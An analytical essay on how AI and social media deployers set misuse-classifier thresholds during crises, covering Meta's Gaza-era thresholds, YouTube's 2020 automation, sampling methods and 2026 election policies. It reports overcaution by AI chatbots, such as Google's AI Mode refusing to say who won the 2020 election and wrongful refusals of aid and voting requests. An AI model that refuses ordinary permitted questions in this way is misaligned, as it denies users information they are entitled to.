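The base-rate correction assumes that only the proportions of misuse and legitimate requests have changed, and that each still looks the way it did before. That assumption can easily fail in a crisis, because fraudsters adopt new lures and genuine appeals start to resemble fake ones.

In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested a related problem, whether software can tell AI-written disaster posts from human ones. They assembled 12,000 short posts about nine disasters in sets of four: a real post, a lightly proofread copy, an AI-written post based on the same facts, and a more emotional version of the AI-written post. They chose each detector's threshold using posts from 42 other disasters, aiming for no more than 5% false positives, then applied it unchanged to the nine.

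On the new disasters, false positive rates ranged from 1.4% to 6.7%, depending on the detector. Of 14 off-the-shelf combinations of method and model, the one with the highest detection rate caught 3.6% of AI-written posts and flagged 5.5% of human ones. Choosing thresholds that balanced the two kinds of error didn't help. One detector then caught 99.7% of AI-written posts but flagged 99.8% of human ones. Changing the threshold can't make a detector useful if its score contains almost no information about what the deployer wants to know.

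Retraining one detector on disaster posts worked better, raising its detection rate to 28.1% with 1.7% false positives. But much of the apparent improvement came from accidental formatting differences, such as stray retweet marks that cleaning had left only in the AI-written posts. Adding a short emotional phrase to AI-written posts, without changing the facts or the author, cut one detector's detection rate from 3.0% to 1.1%. If a misuse classifier is similarly sensitive to tone, its scores could shift when thousands of frightened people start writing to a chatbot.

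The study is only indirect evidence about misuse classifiers. Detecting AI authorship is a different task from detecting misuse, because a survivor can use AI to write a true report and a person can write a false one without it. The detectors also classified one short post at a time, while a deployer can use the whole conversation and the account's history. Because the off-the-shelf detectors performed at about chance level, the results can't show how much a good classifier would deteriorate. Still, they give a deployer reason to doubt that a threshold tuned on past disasters will produce the same error rates in the next one.

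### Milder responses to the same score

Deployers can also respond to a suspicious request with something milder than a block. In the crisis example, seven requests with a score of 0.25 would include, on average, one case of misuse and six legitimate requests, so blocking them all would prevent a loss of 4 and cause a loss of 6. Suppose a milder response would prevent half as much loss from misuse and cause each legitimate user a tenth as much loss as a block. Applied to all seven requests, it would prevent a loss of 2 and cause a loss of 0.6.

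With those numbers, the milder response is best when the probability of misuse is between about 5% and 31%. Blocking is best only above 31%, compared with 20% when the deployer can only block or allow. A deployer with a good mild response should therefore act on more requests but block fewer.

Human review is the most accurate of these responses and the hardest to expand quickly. Hu simulated sending the half of each model's decisions with the lowest confidence to a reviewer. The error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B, because that model was often confident when it was wrong. No deployer could review half of ten million requests, and even the 54,450 flagged ones would take about 900 hours at a minute each. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on requests with scores near the threshold, where their judgment is most likely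 to change the decision.

Delaying a response burdens legitimate users less than blocking it. OpenAI pauses some cybersecurity and biology requests while it runs another automated check, and shows the response if it passes. Users who don't want to wait can sometimes retry with a faster, less capable model. A delay of a few seconds would hardly bother someone filling in an aid form, and it gives the deployer time to run a slower, more accurate classifier. The delay itself would do little to stop a patient fraudster, so most of the benefit depends on how accurate the second check is.

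The deployer can also change what happens after a request is flagged. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to a Fable model, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. This seems to reduce performance much less than a refusal does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test of practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it answered itself, while the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much diversion lowers performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut Fable 5's score from 93% to 56%.

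Switching to a weaker model makes sense for requests related to cyberattacks and bioweapons, where a more capable model could do more harm. It would do little to prevent most event-driven misuse, because even a weak model can write a convincing fake charity appeal. Changing the form of the output is more promising. For example, an image tool could return an obvious drawing when someone asks for a photograph of a bombed street. A volunteer could still use the drawing in an appeal, but it would be useless as false evidence of an attack.

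Deployers can also limit volume, since a survivor needs one aid application while a fraud operation may need hundreds of messages. A daily limit on near-identical appeals would slow the operation without affecting the survivor. However, it would also restrict a charity writing to its donors, and it wouldn't stop someone who needs only one convincing fake. OpenAI similarly can add temporary checks to everything an account sends to certain models after the account makes many potentially risky cybersecurity or biology requests in a short time.

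Stronger limits can affect innocent people who share an account. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that builds on OpenAI's models can supply a separate identifier for each of its users. OpenAI may then suspend only the suspicious user, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, it may suspend the whole organization's access to the affected models for seven days, and the organization has to contact support to get access back sooner. If a deployer applied the same rule to suspected relief scams, one dishonest user of an aid group's chatbot could cause everyone else to lose access to it for the first week after a hurricane.

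## What stricter enforcement costs and how to measure it

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments increased sharply on Instagram, and Meta lowered its threshold for automatically hiding comments. Its filter for hostile speech had hidden a comment only if the estimated probability that it broke the rules was at least 80%. Meta lowered that threshold to 40% in several countries in the region and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article.

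The 40% threshold worked well in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A Meta spokesperson said more of the comments there broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold further to match the results elsewhere.

Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world, and some staff were angry. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) quotes one who wrote on an internal forum for Muslim employees, "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment." The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* describes internal messages in which an engineer worried that the change might bias the system against Palestinian users.

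The two sides had different ideas of equal treatment. Meta wanted a similar result in every region, but its different thresholds meant that a comment scored at 30% would disappear if it came from Gaza and stay up if it came from Tel Aviv. Hostile comments in Hebrew faced even less filtering because Meta was not using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments. The classifier had too little data to work properly, The Hill reported.

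The threshold formula from the previous section gives a rough check on Meta's numbers. If the harm from each kind of error stays the same, a cut from 80% to 40% makes sense when the ratio of hostile to ordinary comments rises sixfold, and a cut to 25% when it rises twelvefold. Ynetnews reports a five- to tenfold rise in comments but doesn't make clear whether that means all comments or only hostile ones. Even if hostile comments had grown tenfold and ordinary ones not at all, the formula would give a threshold of 29%. To justify 25%, Meta would have needed another reason, such as a belief that each hostile comment did more harm than usual, which is plausible in a war.

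Meta's tools also had trouble with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic, so the scores may have been unreliable. If the scores were accurate, 60–75% of the comments that the second cut newly hid were legitimate. Otherwise, nobody can work out that share from the threshold.

### The Oversight Board's rulings

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts, overturned two automatic removals in December 2023. Meta had told the Board that, for content from Israel and Gaza in any language, the company had lowered the thresholds of classifiers that remove graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The Board gave no percentages for these classifiers, so the 40% and 25% reported for hidden comments may not apply to them.

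One of the two posts was an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed it for graphic violence and rejected the user's appeal, both times without human review. When the Board took up the case, Meta said it could not be sure the video had broken the rule, and that it should have left the post up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness.

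According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake. But Meta's software had rejected the appeal because it rated the video as very likely to break the rules, so it might have removed the video under the old threshold too. The case is better evidence against automating appeals than against lowering thresholds, because a classifier that reviews its own decision will usually repeat its mistake.

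Meta did take one step to protect users. It normally gives an account a "strike" for each violation, and enough strikes can lead to a suspension. During the war, it withheld strikes when its software removed a video for matching one in a bank of known violating videos. The exemption covered only these matches, so it apparently didn't protect people whose posts a classifier had removed at a lowered threshold. The Board thought withholding strikes helped but wasn't enough, since Meta still removed the posts.

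In the other ruling, *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the Oversight Board was more sympathetic to strict enforcement. Meta had removed a video of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life, which a user had posted to show the horror of the attack. The Board agreed with Meta's initial decision to ban all such footage, because the videos could humiliate the hostages and Hamas might have broadcast worse. But it thought Meta relaxed the ban too slowly once families were sharing the videos to plead for the hostages' release. Around October 20, Meta began allowing the videos from selected accounts that get extra human review. Everyone else had to wait until November 16, because Meta was unsure it had enough reviewers, and Meta did not announce the change until December 5.

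Meta kept the lowered thresholds even longer. It had called them temporary, but on December 11, 65 days after the attack, it still had not returned them to their earlier levels. JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* notes that the Board could not tell whether another temporary measure, the exception for hostage videos, was part of Meta's crisis protocol or had been improvised by staff.

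### What 1,050 complaints can show

The largest public collection of alleged errors is in Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). The advocacy group asked social media users, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, to send evidence of any unfair restriction on posts about Israel and Palestine. By November 28 it had 1,285 reports. After discarding reports that had too little evidence or concerned posts that might have incited violence, it counted 1,050 cases in which Meta had suppressed peaceful speech, all but one involving support for Palestinians.

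Human Rights Watch cautions that this split "does not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship". People who follow a human rights group, or who heard about its appeal from friends, are not a random sample of users. The group also had no way to count the posts that Meta handled correctly, so an error rate can't be calculated from the collection.

Most of the cases probably had little to do with the lowered thresholds, which applied to content from Israel and Gaza. The posts came from more than 60 countries and were mainly in English. According to a Human Rights Watch press release (2023), Meta cited its policy on dangerous organizations in hundreds of cases. At the time, that policy banned "praise" of groups such as Hamas. The collection's most useful finding for other companies may be that more than 300 users could not appeal because the appeal system malfunctioned, so their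 cases would be missing from any estimate of Meta's accuracy based on appeals.

The BBC instead compared engagement with news organizations' Facebook pages. In the year after the attack, engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian organizations, rose by 37% for 20 Israeli ones, and nearly doubled for 30 Arabic-language ones based elsewhere. The comparison groups make it hard to attribute the drop to a general loss of interest in the war. But engagement depends on recommendations and readers' access to electricity and the internet, as well as on moderation. Meta said that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement, and denied deliberately suppressing anyone.

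### What Meta changed afterwards

By December 2024, Meta had told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes from the start of the war, though it didn't say when. It had also narrowed some of its rules. Meta (2024) reports that it replaced the ban on "praise" with a ban on "glorification" and stopped giving strikes for unclear references to banned events or ideologies.

Other changes addressed problems that an outside review found in Meta's handling of an earlier conflict in May 2021. The review concluded that Meta's systems flagged Arabic content at a "significantly higher" rate than Hebrew content, according to News Sniffer's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*. In November 2024, Meta began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. In its final update on the review's 21 recommendations, Meta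 counts 16 as complete (Meta, 2025). The company gave up on two more in that update: telling users more precisely why they had received a strike, and measuring attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts.

In January 2025 Meta reversed its approach to thresholds. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything, and conceded that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. In the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. These are worldwide averages, so they can't show whether Meta is now as accurate in Palestinian Arabic as in English, or how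 accurate it would be in the first week of another war.

### YouTube in 2020

YouTube made a similar choice for a different reason. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that when the pandemic sent many reviewers home, the company let software remove more videos without human review, rather than remove only what the remaining staff had time to check. It knew this would remove some harmless videos. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted more errors.

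YouTube says it removed more than twice as many videos as in the previous quarter, but the figures in Tubefilter (2020), 11.4 million and 6.1 million, show a rise of 87%. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as before. The share of appeals that succeeded doubled from 25% to 50%.

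That doubling suggests that the removals had become less accurate, but we can infer very little about the actual error rate from these figures. Only 1.4% of all removed videos were reinstated. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, about 5.7 million removals were mistakes. The actual error rate is presumably between these two estimates, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. YouTube had also stopped giving strikes for most unreviewed removals, which was fairer to users but gave them less reason to appeal.

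Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred removed videos would have narrowed the range far more than 325,000 appeals did. By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back.

### Chatbots that won't answer election questions

A week before the 2026 US midterms, AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, would not tell Americans who had won the 2020 presidential election. It named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024. For 2020, it suggested looking up the official results (Bickerton, 2026, *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*). Google blamed a "technology gap", and the problem appeared to be fixed by October 29. Google's separate Gemini app named Joe Biden as the 2020 winner (Katz, 2026, *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*).

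The cause is uncertain. In *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, Molloy (2026) collects tests by journalists who got a normal answer when they connected from Taiwan, Russia, France, Canada or Britain. AI Mode also declined to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election (she was not). A filter for American election questions would produce this pattern, but as Molloy points out, nobody outside Google can check.

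Whatever the cause, Gemini's missing answer looked political because Trump has repeatedly claimed that the 2020 election was rigged. One newspaper writer asked whether Gemini was trying to win a Republican primary. A deployer that blocks election questions to stay neutral should test the filter before launch on matched questions, such as who won each of the last three elections.

The case for declining questions about how to vote is stronger. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had all become more willing to answer questions about the midterms, but a study found that nearly a third of their voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An outdated registration deadline could keep someone from voting, so a link to the election office may be more helpful than an answer. That reasoning doesn't apply to questions about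 the result of an election held six years earlier.

### A refused request and a removed post

A single mistaken refusal by a chatbot probably does less damage to public debate than a mistaken removal of a post by Meta. When Meta removes a post, people lose access to something already published, which in a war may be evidence of a crime. A refusal doesn't remove anything published, and the user can often reword the request, try another company's chatbot, or write the text without help.

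A mistaken refusal may do more damage to the person asking. Someone who has pasted in a suspicious message about flood aid needs to know whether it is a scam before sending their bank details. A reporter may need a quick translation of a militant group's statement, which contains the language that extremism classifiers are trained to detect. The privacy of their requests does not help these users when they are refused.

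Chatbot errors are also harder for outsiders to find. Human Rights Watch could collect screenshots because many users knew that Meta had removed their posts. AI Mode pointed users to a website instead of naming the 2020 winner, with no message explaining that this was a refusal. People noticed because the answer is well known. A survivor who gets a vague reply about relief grants may conclude that the chatbot has no better answer. Few complaints after a deployer lowers a threshold are therefore weak evidence that the change did little harm.

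Error rates from social media don't carry over to generative AI, because the classifiers, the content and the share of misuse all differ. But any company that automates more decisions during a crisis, lets the same software handle appeals and sets no end date for these measures is likely to run into Meta's problems.

### The harm from enforcing too little

Loose enforcement also harms people. After Meta raised its thresholds in 2025, it halved its mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, the prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Bullying also rose slightly, though Meta attributed this to a spike in March.

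Averages can conceal much larger effects on particular people. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives. The article also lists several recent attacks on politicians, so political hostility may have been growing anyway, and Meta's changes may not explain the whole rise. Even so, a fourfold rise in threats would be a serious harm to anyone receiving them.

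The same people often suffer from both too little enforcement and too much. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, accuses Meta of censoring Palestinians while leaving Hebrew incitement against them unchecked. A higher removal threshold for everyone would have restored some of the Palestinians' comments but left up even more of the incitement. A working Hebrew classifier and better Arabic data could have reduced both problems. Similarly, in a disaster, immigrants who write in a language the classifier handles badly may be refused help with aid forms and be easy targets for scams it misses.

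A deployer has to sample both wrongful blocks and missed misuse. If it measures only wrongful blocks, it will see reasons to loosen enforcement but none to tighten it, and the opposite happens if it measures only missed misuse.

### Sampling blocked requests

Suppose that reviewers read a random sample of 400 blocked requests and find 36 real cases of misuse. Precision is then 36/400, or 9%. The 95% margin of error is

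1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 400) = 0.028

or about 3 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 6% and 12%. In the earlier crisis example, where the deployer blocked 54,450 requests, that would mean somewhere between 48,000 and 51,000 wrongful blocks. Since the deployer was aiming for at least 20%, the sample is easily large enough to show that the threshold is too low. At a minute per request, the review takes less than seven hours.

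This is far worse than Meta's 91%, but Meta's figure averages over many kinds of content. The hypothetical deployer is looking at a single topic where misuse is very rare.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more when precision is low. If they wrongly label 2% of legitimate requests as misuse, they add about seven false cases to the 36. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that Meta may have two people label each item and a third settle disagreements. Reviewers also shouldn't see the classifier's score, since a high score could sway them.

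The deployer should calculate precision separately for each type of misuse. Suppose it blocks 1,000,000 spam requests with 99% precision and 10,000 donation appeals with 9% precision. Overall precision is 98%, yet about nine in ten of the blocked appeals were legitimate. In *False Positive Volume* (2025), Meta calculates total wrongful removals by estimating precision for each type of harm, multiplying the error share by the number of removals of that type, and adding up the results. Meta also warns that major events can cause more wrongful removals by increasing enforcement, even if precision stays the same.

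### Sampling allowed requests

Missed misuse is much harder to measure. In the crisis example, the current threshold lets through 500 cases of misuse among 9,940,550 allowed requests, so a random sample of 400 allowed requests would almost certainly contain none of them.

Sampling heavily among requests that were nearly blocked is more efficient. Suppose 40,000 allowed requests scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of them and find 10 cases of misuse. Each sampled request represents 40, so the estimate for that group is 400 cases. Reviewers also read 4,000 of the other 9.9 million allowed requests and find no misuse.

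When a sample of *n* requests contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 4,000 requests, that is 0.075%, which would allow for more than 7,000 missed cases. The deployer can therefore be fairly sure that it is missing several hundred attempts, but it can't rule out thousands that its classifier doesn't recognize at all. User reports, linked accounts and test requests from staff may reveal some of those.

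### Results by language and region

An overall sample will contain few requests in smaller languages. If only 20 of the 400 sampled blocks are in Haitian Creole and one of them is real misuse, precision in that language could be anywhere from nearly zero to 25%. To get a margin of about 3 points for Haitian Creole too, the deployer needs a separate sample of about 400 blocks in that language, reviewed by people who read it well.

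Precision alone can hide unequal treatment, as these invented figures show.

| | English | Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 9,000,000 | 90,000 |
| Wrongly blocked | 36,000 | 1,800 |
| Correctly blocked | 3,600 | 180 |
| Precision | 9% | 9% |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 0.4% | 2% |

The classifier looks equally accurate in both languages, but a Creole speaker with a legitimate request is five times as likely to be refused. The deployer needs to measure both accuracy and the refusal rate for legitimate requests. It should also break both figures down by region, using location data no more precise than necessary, because language alone doesn't show how serious a wrongful block would be. A hurricane survivor in Florida and a student in Paris may both write in French, but the block would have very different consequences for them.

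### Appeals, trial runs and changes over time

Deployers can use appeals to find where a classifier is going wrong if a person reviews them. If half the successful appeals concern aid forms, the deployer can sample more of the classifier's decisions about aid forms. It can also count how often people reword a refused request and then get an answer. Fraudsters reword requests too, so reviewers need to read a sample of these cases before treating the original refusals as errors.

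Before making a threshold stricter, a deployer can run the new setting in a trial mode that records which additional requests it would have blocked but still answers them. In the crisis example, only one in 600 of the additional blocks at the low threshold would be correct, so reviewers who read 400 of them would probably find one real case or none. Finding none would imply that probably fewer than 1% of the new blocks were correct, which is enough to reject the change for ordinary relief scams, though a 1% rate might justify it if the misuse could kill people.

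A trial lets through the additional misuse that the stricter setting would catch, so it suits fake donation appeals better than bioweapons. It also can't show how people would react to a refusal. Some would give up on a legitimate request, and some fraudsters would find wording that the stricter setting doesn't catch. The deployer can learn about these reactions after the trial by applying the stricter setting to a small random share of accounts and comparing them with the rest.

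Sampling has to continue after a change goes live. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives very briefly in late 2025. A deployer that samples once a quarter could miss such an episode. Sampling sixty blocked requests a day would reveal a large change within a day or two and provide more than 400 labels each week.

The labels must also keep the same meaning. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported more nudity, graphic violence and bullying on Facebook, largely because the company had improved its reviewers' training. If a deployer hires temporary reviewers for a storm, its measured precision could likewise change because they label requests differently. To check, the deployer can mix a few dozen requests that its regular staff labeled before the storm into the new reviewers' work and see whether they agree.

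## Policies and product changes prepared before the event

A pre-positioned policy is a rule or product change that a deployer writes and tests before an event, with stated conditions for starting and ending it. Preparing early leaves time for a trial run and for finding reviewers who read the right languages, which isn't possible on the night of an attack. Three AI companies published their plans for the 2026 US midterms in advance, and these plans show what companies do when they have plenty of notice.

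### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google prepared for 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all tried to send voters to official information. OpenAI and Google added live vote counts from the Associated Press to their products, along with data from Democracy Works, a US nonprofit that compiles voting rules with election officials. Claude shows a banner linking to the nonprofit's TurboVote service alongside its own answer. That answer may still give an outdated deadline, though the sample banner warns of this, according to Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. When Anthropic tested two Claude models on more than 600 questions about the midterms, they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time.

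The companies differ more on campaigning. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, as well as political ads on ChatGPT. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for briefings, translation and everyday writing. OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled". Bernard also noticed in June that OpenAI's formal policy still banned any use for "political campaigning". Anthropic prohibited writing campaign material in 2024, but in its 2026 tests it treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request. A campaign that wants a batch of leaflets may therefore get a different answer from each company.

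On October 20, OpenAI announced it was returning cartoon-like drawings when people asked for images that showed election interference or might discourage voting. Someone who asks for a photograph of an official burning ballots gets a drawing, which would work as satire but not as evidence of fraud. OpenAI published no figures on how often the rule applies or affects harmless requests. The rule would probably miss a request that hides its subject, such as one for men carrying boxes out of a school at night, which someone could later caption as stolen ballots. The announcement came a day after early voting began in Texas, though OpenAI may have started applying the rule earlier.

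Google promised something similar on September 9. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) mentions "additional protections to limit the creation of misleading election-related images" but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't test whether they work. Other companies had published even less by June. Bernard found no information in Meta's election statement about safeguards for its own AI models, no update from Microsoft since the previous election, and no clear election policy at xAI, the company behind Grok.

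### What Anthropic's tests can show

Of the three, only Anthropic included misuse test results in its election plan. Its staff wrote 300 harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and paired them with 300 legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would score only 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which would be one mistake in 600.

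These scores are good, but 300 legitimate requests are too few to rule out a large number of wrongful refusals. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 attempts, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. In the earlier crisis example, a 1% error rate on 9,990,000 legitimate requests a week would mean 99,900 wrongful refusals. To show that the rate was below 0.05%, the deployer would need about 6,000 legitimate test requests without a mistake.

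Anthropic also simulated influence operations in conversations that built up step by step, as a real operator's might. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94% of the time. But an operator can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 46%. Real attempts are not independent, and the test leaves out the monitoring Anthropic adds after release, so this is only a reason not to rely on the model's refusals alone.

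In another test, models tried to plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction. Anthropic published all these results in April. A deployer that releases a new model after testing but before the vote has to run the tests again.

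### Permanent rules and temporary ones

Election measures are easier to judge when the permanent ones are separated from those introduced for a particular election. The table lists the main measures the three companies announced.

| Measure | Company | When it applies | Published end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on scaled campaign messaging | OpenAI | All year | None |
| Classifiers and investigators | Anthropic | All year | None |
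| Invisible watermarks on images | OpenAI, Google | All year | None |
| Voting banners | Anthropic | US and Brazilian elections | None |
| Live vote counts | OpenAI, Google | After polls close | None, but the count itself ends |
| No political ads | OpenAI | "This cycle" | No date |
| Drawings instead of photorealistic images | OpenAI | Announced two weeks before the midterms | None |
| Limits on misleading election images | Google | Announced eight weeks before the midterms | None |

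None of the temporary restrictions has an end date. The restriction on drawings may well deserve to be permanent, since false pictures of ballot-burning can also do harm after a vote. If so, OpenAI should defend it as a permanent rule and give figures on its errors.

A temporary restriction can persist, as Google's did. In December 2023, Google announced that it would restrict Gemini's answers to election questions, and it later extended restrictions to other products, including the AI summaries in Search. Bernard found in June 2026, 19 months after the 2024 election, that Gemini was answering such questions again but that the default search page still left out AI content. Outsiders could easily mistake a leftover rule like this for a new one. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI began returning lists of links instead of written answers around February 2, 2026, during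 the group's study. The change seemed greater for election questions than for others. When the researchers asked the AI why, it answered that the aim was greater accuracy, but a chatbot is an unreliable source on its maker's decisions, and a dated public notice would have been better.

Watermarks are the election measure most useful in other crises because they are already in an image when someone needs to check it, even if an attack happens without warning. OpenAI's images carry SynthID, an invisible Google watermark that can survive a screenshot, and C2PA metadata, which records where an image came from but is easy to remove. A determined forger can strip both, according to the FAQ for OpenAI's own checking tool.

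### A fake video of Haifa

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published comparable plans for sudden crises. Meta has a crisis protocol for its social networks, but a case from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran shows that such a protocol may achieve little.

Two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings, with text claiming to show the Israeli city of Haifa live. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video drew more than 700,000 views. Six users filed nine reports about it, but Meta's software didn't send it to a human reviewer. A classifier put it in the queue for independent fact-checkers the same day, but none of them reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

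The Board took up the case five months later. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) explains that the company left the video up because it removes misinformation mainly when it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. Meta could have added a "High Risk AI" label, but only its in-house policy teams can apply one, and they first looked at the video after the Board had selected it. They decided that too much time had passed by then for a label to matter.

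Meta's crisis protocol was already active in Israel, since October 2023, and in Iran, since the fighting began. Activation brought extra support for fact-checkers but left the automated systems and their thresholds unchanged. Meta had lowered the thresholds in 2023, and given what happened then, leaving them alone may have been wise. But activation didn't get the video to anyone who could label it.

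In March 2026, the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have applied the label. It agreed that the video could stay up because it was unlikely to cause violence. It's uncertain how much the label would have helped. Several commenters had already pointed out that the video was AI-made, and the label doesn't limit how widely a post spreads, although people who try to share the post may see a warning. Some Board members thought labels of this kind should also limit distribution.

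Investigating the page was more effective than examining the video. When the Board asked Meta who ran the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts for violations such as misrepresenting identity and artificially boosting engagement. Disabling them removed the page, which had been eligible to earn money from viewers. An AI company could also investigate accounts, since their behavior may reveal deception that is not visible in a single picture.

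The Board made seven recommendations. Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, a post by the Board's co-chair, gives Meta's response of May 8:

| What the Board asked for | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| A separate set of rules for AI-made content | Declined |
| Crisis detection that doesn't depend on tips from outside partners | Already covered, Meta says |
| Visible information about where content came from | Partly implemented |
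| Better tools for detecting AI-made images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
| Watermarks and origin data on the output of Meta's own AI tools | Partly implemented |
| Much more frequent use of the high-risk labels | Assessing feasibility |
| Published penalties for failing to disclose AI use | Assessing feasibility |

Mansour notes that a few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years. The most relevant here is the disputed one about outside tips. Meta says its experts prepare lists of false claims before critical events so that it can act on them at scale. Mansour objects that this works only for crises Meta can predict. He is right that Meta can't predict the date of an attack, but some of the false claims that follow one are predictable. Rumors about a suspect's religion or immigration status followed both the Southport attack and the Liverpool car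 ramming, so a deployer could test in advance how its chatbot answers questions about an unnamed attacker.

Watermarks on AI-made videos would not have solved the problem by themselves, because Meta could automatically label only still images and relied on users to disclose AI-made video. For watermarks to work, the company that makes a video tool has to add them, and the platform that shows the video has to detect them and label it.

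### Stopping payments and adding warnings

X wrote its main rule for the 2026 Iran war after the war had started. On March 3, three days into the fighting, it announced that it would stop sharing revenue for 90 days with anyone who posted an AI-made video of armed conflict without disclosing that it was AI-made. Repeat offenders lose the payments permanently. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* describes this as X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI use. 404 Media reported that users can still post the videos.

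X's rule targets people who make fakes for money and restricts very little speech. It does nothing about state operators or others who don't need the income. Enforcement is uncertain because X relies on Community Notes and metadata to find violations, according to Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage?* (2026). Most proposed notes are never published, and users can strip metadata before they post. The rule covers only armed conflict, so a fake video of a flood or a terrorist attack may still earn money.

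The penalty lasts 90 days, but X has announced no end date for the rule itself. Leaving the rule in place does little harm in this case, since honest people have no need to pass off invented war footage as real. X could have written the same rule years earlier and applied it to every kind of disaster.

Chatbots need a different measure, because their errors can spread without any malicious user. One option is a warning shown during live incidents, as researchers at the Alan Turing Institute proposed. A deployer could write the warning in advance and leave a blank for the event. It might tell users that facts about the attack are still emerging and that the chatbot can't reliably judge whether a picture is genuine, then direct them to where the police are posting updates.

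Such a warning blocks nobody, so a deployer can show it within minutes and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. However, people who see warnings often may stop reading them, and a chatbot that confidently calls a fake picture genuine is still misleading its users, even with a general warning above its answer. For the first day or so, it would be safer for the chatbot to decline to authenticate any pictures of the event, while still explaining what police and reporters have confirmed.

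### What crisis law requires

Few laws require AI companies to prepare these measures. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act has two provisions for crises. Article 36 lets the European Commission require very large platforms and search engines to assess whether they contribute to a serious threat to public security or health, and to take steps against it. The companies choose the specific steps. The requirement can last three months, and the Commission may extend it by up to three more. Article 48 provides for voluntary protocols, which should state when they start, how long they last, and that a public report will follow. The act's introductory text lists hurricanes and earthquakes among the possible causes of a crisis.

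Both articles have applied since February 2024, but they cover a chatbot only if it is part of a platform or search engine that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated as very large. They probably cover Grok's replies on X, because X is a designated platform. A chatbot that searches the web could count as a search engine. One that only answers its own users from what it learned in training is much harder to fit into either category.

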